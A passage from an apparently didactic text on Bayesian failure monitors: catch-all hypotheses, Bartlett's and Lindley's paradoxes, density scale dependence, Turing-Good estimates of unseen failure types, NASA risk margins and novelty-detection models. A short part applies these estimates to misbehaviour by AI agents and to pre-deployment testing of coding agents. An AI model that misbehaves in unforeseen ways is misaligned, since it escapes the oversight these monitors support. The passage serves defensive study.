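$$B=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\exp\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{1+\tau^2}\right)$$

This is the formula for the Edinburgh X-factor with a variance multiplier of $1+\tau^2$. For a reading three standard errors from normal, the two parts of the formula are:

| Spread $\tau$ | Penalty for width | Gain from better fit | Bayes factor |
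|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 57 | 18 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 90 | 3 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 90 | 0.3 |

The gain from better fit cannot exceed $e^{4.5}$, or 90, while the penalty grows in proportion to the spread. With a spread of 300, the reading favours "normal" by more than three to one, even though a normal sensor strays this far only 0.27% of the time. The best spread for detecting a failure from a single reading is $\sqrt{z^2-1}$, here about 2.8, so a catch-all works best on failures whose size is close to its spread.

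*The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that the Bayes factor for the diffuse hypothesis falls to zero as its variance grows without limit, whatever the data. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox. Even a reading five standard errors from normal would be evidence against a catch-all with a spread of more than about 268,000 standard errors.

Dennis Lindley described a closely related paradox in 1957, and *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) credits Maurice Bartlett with a crucial correction to it. In Lindley's version, the amount of data grows while the p-value stays the same. With a hundred times as much data, the standard error is a tenth as large, so a catch-all whose spread was 3 standard errors now has a spread of 30. If the average reading is again 3 standard errors from normal, the Bayes factor falls from 18 to 3. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's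 paradox* (2013) notes that the two versions are mathematically equivalent.

Lindley's version is less worrying for a monitor. As readings accumulate, a lasting fault's distance from normal, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of their number instead of staying at 3. The gain from better fit therefore eventually exceeds the penalty. A catch-all that is too wide will detect a lasting fault late, but may miss a brief one altogether.

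*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) mentions a proposal to raise the prior weight of a diffuse hypothesis as its distribution widens. In the example, multiplying the prior weight by ten would almost exactly offset widening the spread from 30 to 300. Setting a monitor's alarm threshold from its false-alarm rate makes much the same correction without changing the prior.

### Sensors that the failure does not affect

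Now add ten sensors that the failure leaves alone. Each reads one standard error from normal, a typical random error. If the catch-all also allows each of them an unknown shift with a spread of 3, each contributes a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\,e^{0.45}\approx 0.50$$

Together the ten contribute a factor of about 0.0009, which lowers the Bayes factor from 18 to 0.016, or about 60 to 1 against a failure. The affected sensor would have to read 4.3 standard errors from normal to bring the Bayes factor back to 1.

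A predictive check is diluted in the same way. The squares of the eleven readings add up to 19, and eleven normal sensors would reach at least that total about 6% of the time. The affected sensor alone had a p-value of 0.27%.

The designer can reduce the loss by assuming that a failure affects only one sensor, without specifying which. The Bayes factor is then the average of the eleven separate factors, which is about 2.1. This catch-all would do worse than the original on a failure that shifted all eleven sensors, because each factor uses the evidence from only one sensor.

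Leaving sensors out also avoids dilution, but the model then can't detect a failure that changes none of the remaining features, just as DUDE couldn't detect paralysis. Smyth's density model used two of the antenna's twelve features, which limited both the dilution and the faults it could detect. Adding a feature can make new failures detectable, but it makes failures that don't affect that feature harder to detect.

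### Flat on which scale?

Whether a distribution is flat also depends on the scale of measurement. Smyth treated every standard deviation of the motor-current signal from 0 to 1 volt as equally likely under the unknown state. Treating every variance from 0 to 1 as equally likely would have put much less probability on small standard deviations. A distribution flat on a logarithmic scale from 1 millivolt to 1 volt would have put much more on them.

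Take the earlier simplified version of his monitor, in which normal values follow a bell curve around 20 millivolts with a spread of 5, and the unknown state has a prior weight of 1%. The posterior probability of the unknown state would be:

| The catch-all is flat in | Reading of 42 millivolts | Reading of 2 millivolts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 67% | 8% |
| Variance | 15% | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of the standard deviation | 87% | 86% |

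The choice among the three distributions can determine whether the monitor detects a nearly dead signal at low readings, even though an engineer might consider any of them a neutral way to represent ignorance. For high readings, the choice matters only near the threshold. All three versions agree once the reading reaches 50 millivolts, because the normal curve falls steeply.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this dependence into a general argument against raising an alarm whenever the density is low. They start from a principle: if two descriptions of an object contain the same information, a detector with unlimited data should give both the same verdict. Density breaks this principle. If $z=f(x)$ is a reversible change of scale, then

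$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. Replacing each reading by its percentile makes the density the same everywhere. A reading at the 99.99th percentile then has the same density as the median, and no threshold can separate them, although the percentiles preserve all the information in the original readings.

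Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a reversible transformation of continuous data can put the points in almost any order of density, including the reverse of the original order. With two or more features, a transformation can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing the distribution of normal data perfectly is therefore not enough to identify abnormal points.

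They illustrate the problem with an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels occupy such a small region of the colour scale that their density equals that of the black ones. A density threshold therefore picks out only the grey pixels, which has some logic because grey is the rarest colour. But a person would notice the white pixels, so the threshold doesn't measure what stands out to a person.

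These proofs rule out a guarantee, but a monitor can still perform well in practice because engineers don't choose their features to mislead it. The paper recommends comparing the normal density with an explicit density for anomalies. A change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A catch-all already makes this comparison, and Bishop's threshold makes it implicitly, using a uniform density for anomalies. The designer still has to choose the anomaly density.

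### Estimating the share of new failures

Past failures can help set the catch-all's prior weight. Turing and Good's rule, applied earlier to misbehaviour by AI agents, uses the share of past failures that are the only one of their type to estimate the share of the next failures that will be of a new type. If a log of 200 failures has 12 that are the only one of their type, the estimate is about 6%.

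This is because 12 of the 200 failures are the only ones of their type, so if one failure is removed at random, there is a 12 in 200 chance that the other 199 include none of its type. That figure estimates the share of failures that would be of a new type after 199 failures, not 200. One more failure can lower this share but not raise it, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using this share to decide when to release software. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true unseen share averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of the runs. Because it is an upper bound only on average, a cautious designer should add a margin.

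With 12 single cases, chance alone could easily move the estimate a few percentage points either way. Guarantees that hold for every distribution of failures are much weaker. A bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, after 200 failures, the true unseen share has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than 12 percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) states that no estimator is guaranteed to become proportionally accurate as data accumulate without assumptions about how common the rare types are.

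The designer can use the same log to predict how often they will need to build a new model. *Rarity of Singletons Matters &amp; Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives Good and Toulmin's formula for the number of new types in a further batch. If 8 types in the log had occurred twice, the next 20 failures should include about $0.1\times12-0.1^2\times8\approx1.1$ new types, ignoring negligible terms. The formula becomes unstable for batches larger than the original log.

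The rule assumes that conditions stay the same and that failures occur independently. An upgrade can introduce faults that the old log doesn't contain. If one loose cable causes thirty alarms, the log gains thirty failures of one type, and the unseen share looks smaller than it is. The result also depends on who or what produced the log. *STADS* (2018) applies the rule to fuzzing, in which a program (the fuzzer) feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the result then describes the fuzzer's inputs, not what users will encounter.

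A developer who recalculates the estimated chance of a new kind of failure after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low, will tend to stop at a lucky moment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with an imaginary bet. Suppose the developer wants to test whether the chance is still at least 5%. A gambler's stake grows by 5% after each test without a new kind of failure and shrinks to 5% of its value after each test with one. If the chance really is 5% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. It would reach that level after 62 tests in a row with no new kind of failure. The full method spreads the gambler's money over many bets of different sizes and starting times, which requires some extra tests but lets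 the developer check the result at any moment.

On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter upper bounds than a version of Good and Turing's rule corrected for repeated checking, and even than a version valid for only one check. It also allows the list of failure types to grow during testing. A failure can count as new if none of the developer's existing fixes would deal with it, which is close to saying that a monitor has no model for it.

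An estimate of 6% would be below the 14% break-even in Shen and Cooper's first outbreak experiment. The 6% is also a share of failures, not of all readings, so if one reading in a thousand comes from a failure, the catch-all's prior weight is only 0.006%.

### NASA's margins for unknown and underappreciated risks

NASA's experience suggests much higher shares for new machines. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, compares the failures engineers had included in their risk calculations with the failures that occurred. For 15 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1995, the failure rate was 28% over the first five launches and about 7% in the long run.

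They suggest how large the additional risk is likely to be, as a multiple of the calculated risk. The last column converts this multiple into a share of the total:

| Type of system | Additional risk ÷ calculated risk | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and risk has levelled off | 0 | 0% |
| Proven technology, little time pressure (Delta rocket) | About 1 | 50% |
| Moderate time pressure (Atlas rocket) | About 2 | 67% |
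| New technology, significant time pressure (Space Shuttle) | About 4 | 80% |
| New technology, extreme time pressure (Molniya and Soyuz rockets) | Up to 9 | Up to 90% |

The gap between 6% and 80% is partly due to the systems' ages. A log of 200 failures comes from a system that has run for some time, whereas NASA's figures describe the first flights. In the launch programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the total risk halved about every 40 flights as engineers fixed each new problem. But an older system can still become riskier. Well into the Shuttle programme, a change in how workers applied foam to the fuel tank raised the estimated probability of losing the crew by about 80%.

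The two figures also measure different things. NASA's figure includes risks that engineers knew about but underestimated. Both Shuttle disasters involved such risks, since engineers knew that the rubber seals could fail in the cold and that falling foam could damage the orbiter. A monitor that modeled foam damage would have needed a higher prior weight for that cause rather than a larger catch-all.

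Some of the evidence also rests on very few events. The nuclear industry had three core-melt accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, about four times the rate a major 1975 study predicted. With only three accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 times the prediction.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put the unknown causes directly into the calculation. They add a branch called "unknown failure causes" to the diagram of ways in which a system can fail. If $P_T$ is the total probability of failure that experts expect from similar systems, and $P_K$ is the probability from the known causes, the new branch gets

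$$P_U=\frac{P_T-P_K}{1-P_K}$$

assuming that known and unknown causes are independent. With a total of 30% and known causes of 10%, the unknown branch gets 22%. The designer doesn't have to imagine the unknown causes, only to judge how often machines of this kind fail. That makes the method usable before the first failure, when Turing and Good's rule has no log to work from.

### Letting the data form new classes

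So far, the catch-all has had a fixed distribution. A Dirichlet process lets a monitor start a new class when an observation fits none of the existing ones, then learn that class's distribution from later observations. After $n$ observations, the next belongs to existing class $j$ with prior probability $n_j/(\alpha+n)$, where $n_j$ is the number already in that class. It starts a new class with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$. A larger $\alpha$, which the designer chooses, produces more new classes.

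In the one-sensor example with a spread of 300, the first reading of 3 gave the catch-all a Bayes factor of 0.3. If a second reading of 3 comes from the same new class, the prediction for that class is already centered near 3, so the second reading alone has a Bayes factor of about 64. It would also be about 64 with a spread of 3. Most of the penalty for width therefore applies only once for each new class, whereas with a fixed catch-all that treats every reading separately, the full penalty applies to every reading.

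Dundar, Akova and Qi (2012), in *Bayesian Nonexhaustive Learning for Online Discovery and Modeling of Emerging Classes*, tested the approach on food bacteria, which they identified from the way colonies scatter laser light. They had 2,054 samples of 28 types and removed four types from the training data. They estimated the distribution for new classes from the known ones, much as Shen and Cooper built their safety net from the differences between known diseases. The table gives the share of samples classified correctly, compared with a classifier trained on all 28 types:

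| Bacteria | Four types withheld | All types in training |
|---|---|---|
| Known types | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| New type 1 | 75.7% | 88.5% |
| New type 2 | 90.7% | 94.1% |
| New type 3 | 99.5% | 100% |
| New type 4 | 99.5% | 100% |

The program split each new type into 1.2 to 2.0 classes on average, so a laboratory would have had few groups to investigate. But the experimenters matched the classes to the true types afterwards, and the published results don't include how many spurious classes the known bacteria produced.

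The formula makes a new class less probable as observations accumulate, which is a drawback in a monitor that runs for years. With $\alpha=10$, the prior probability of a new class is about 1% after 1,000 observations and 0.01% after 100,000, no matter how many new classes have appeared recently. Dundar and colleagues suggest a Pitman–Yor process, in which the probability also depends on how many classes the program has already found.

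*A Two-Stage Bayesian Semiparametric Model for Novelty Detection with Robust Prior Information* (Denti, Cappozzo and Greselin, 2020) presents BRAND, a model that combines a Dirichlet process with informative priors for the known classes. BRAND first estimates each known class from labelled examples, ignoring the most extreme ones. It then divides new data among these classes and a novelty component, which can form any number of new classes.

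In a test on X-ray measurements of wheat, BRAND learned two varieties and received 105 new kernels, 35 of them from a third variety. It labelled 31 kernels as new, and 28 of those came from the third variety. It assigned the other seven from that variety to one of the known ones. In a test on light spectra of meat, it had no examples of beef but labelled all 32 beef samples as new, along with four spectra that the experimenters had altered and two unusual turkey samples. It then put the beef in one group and most of the altered and unusual samples in another. Such grouping helps an investigator separate a new kind of failure from a few faulty readings. BRAND was less accurate on the known types, classifying more of the turkey samples as chicken than as turkey.

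The informative priors can also fail. In a simulation, Denti and colleagues swapped 12% of the labels between two known classes. When the priors were strong and based on all the labelled examples, the model assigned both classes to the novelty component. Excluding the extreme examples prevented this. Many apparently new cases can therefore result from poor estimates of the known causes.

### The price of not knowing a change's size

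Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that studies decisions made as data arrive, provides a lower limit on detection delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, when the size of a change is known and false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable worst-case average delay is approximately

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms and $I$ is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio that each reading contributes after the change. A shift of $\delta$ standard errors per reading has $I=\delta^2/2$.

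The earlier formula for the Bayes factor shows what happens when the size is unknown. After $n$ readings with a lasting shift $\delta$, the logarithm of the Bayes factor is typically about

$$\frac{n\delta^2}{2}-\frac12\ln(1+n\tau^2)$$

A monitor that knew the size would have only the first term. Suppose that the shift is one standard error and that the monitor needs a Bayes factor of 1,000 to raise an alarm. If the readings average exactly what one would expect, the number required is:

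| What the monitor assumes | Readings until the alarm |
|---|---|
| The exact size of the shift | 14 |
| Unknown size, spread 3 | 19 |
| Unknown size, spread 30 | 24 |
| Unknown size, spread 300 | 29 |
| Spread 3, plus ten unaffected sensors that may each have shifted | 76 |
| Spread 3, but only one of the eleven sensors has shifted | 24 |

Not knowing the size delays detection by five readings here, and each tenfold increase in the spread adds about five more. A stricter threshold hardly changes this extra delay. With a spread of 3, raising the threshold to a Bayes factor of a million increases it only from 5.3 readings to 5.8. In theory, it grows only with the logarithm of $\ln\gamma$. The ten irrelevant sensors add 57 readings, far more than making the catch-all a hundred times too wide does.

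In *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, Ross (2026) simulates a monitor that records the time between failures of a process that normally fails at a rate of 10 per unit of time. When the rate rose to 40, the monitor raised an alarm after an average of 6.6 failures if its prior for an abnormal period was centred on a rate of about 40, 9.7 failures if the prior was centred on 20, and 7.8 if it was centred on 100.

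When the rate fell to 5, the monitor centred on 40 missed the change in 77% of first episodes and 44% of second ones, each lasting 50 failures. A simpler monitor that compares a rate of exactly 40 with the normal rate of 10 shows why. For that monitor, a gap of length $y$ between failures has a likelihood ratio of $4e^{-30y}$ in favour of the abnormal state. At a true rate of 40, the average gap is 0.025, which favours the abnormal state by a factor of 1.9. At a true rate of 5, the average gap is 0.2, which favours the normal state by a factor of about 100. Longer gaps therefore increase the probability that the monitor assigns to the normal state. Ross's prior allowed a range of rates around 40, which probably explains why his monitor detected some of the falls.

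A drop in recorded failures may be good news in a factory, or it may mean that a sensor has stopped recording them. Ross suggests a mixture of priors that covers both increases and decreases in the failure rate. If half the weight stayed on higher rates, the mixture would at most halve the evidence for a rise. If each failure multiplies that evidence by 1.9, halving it would delay the alarm by about one failure.
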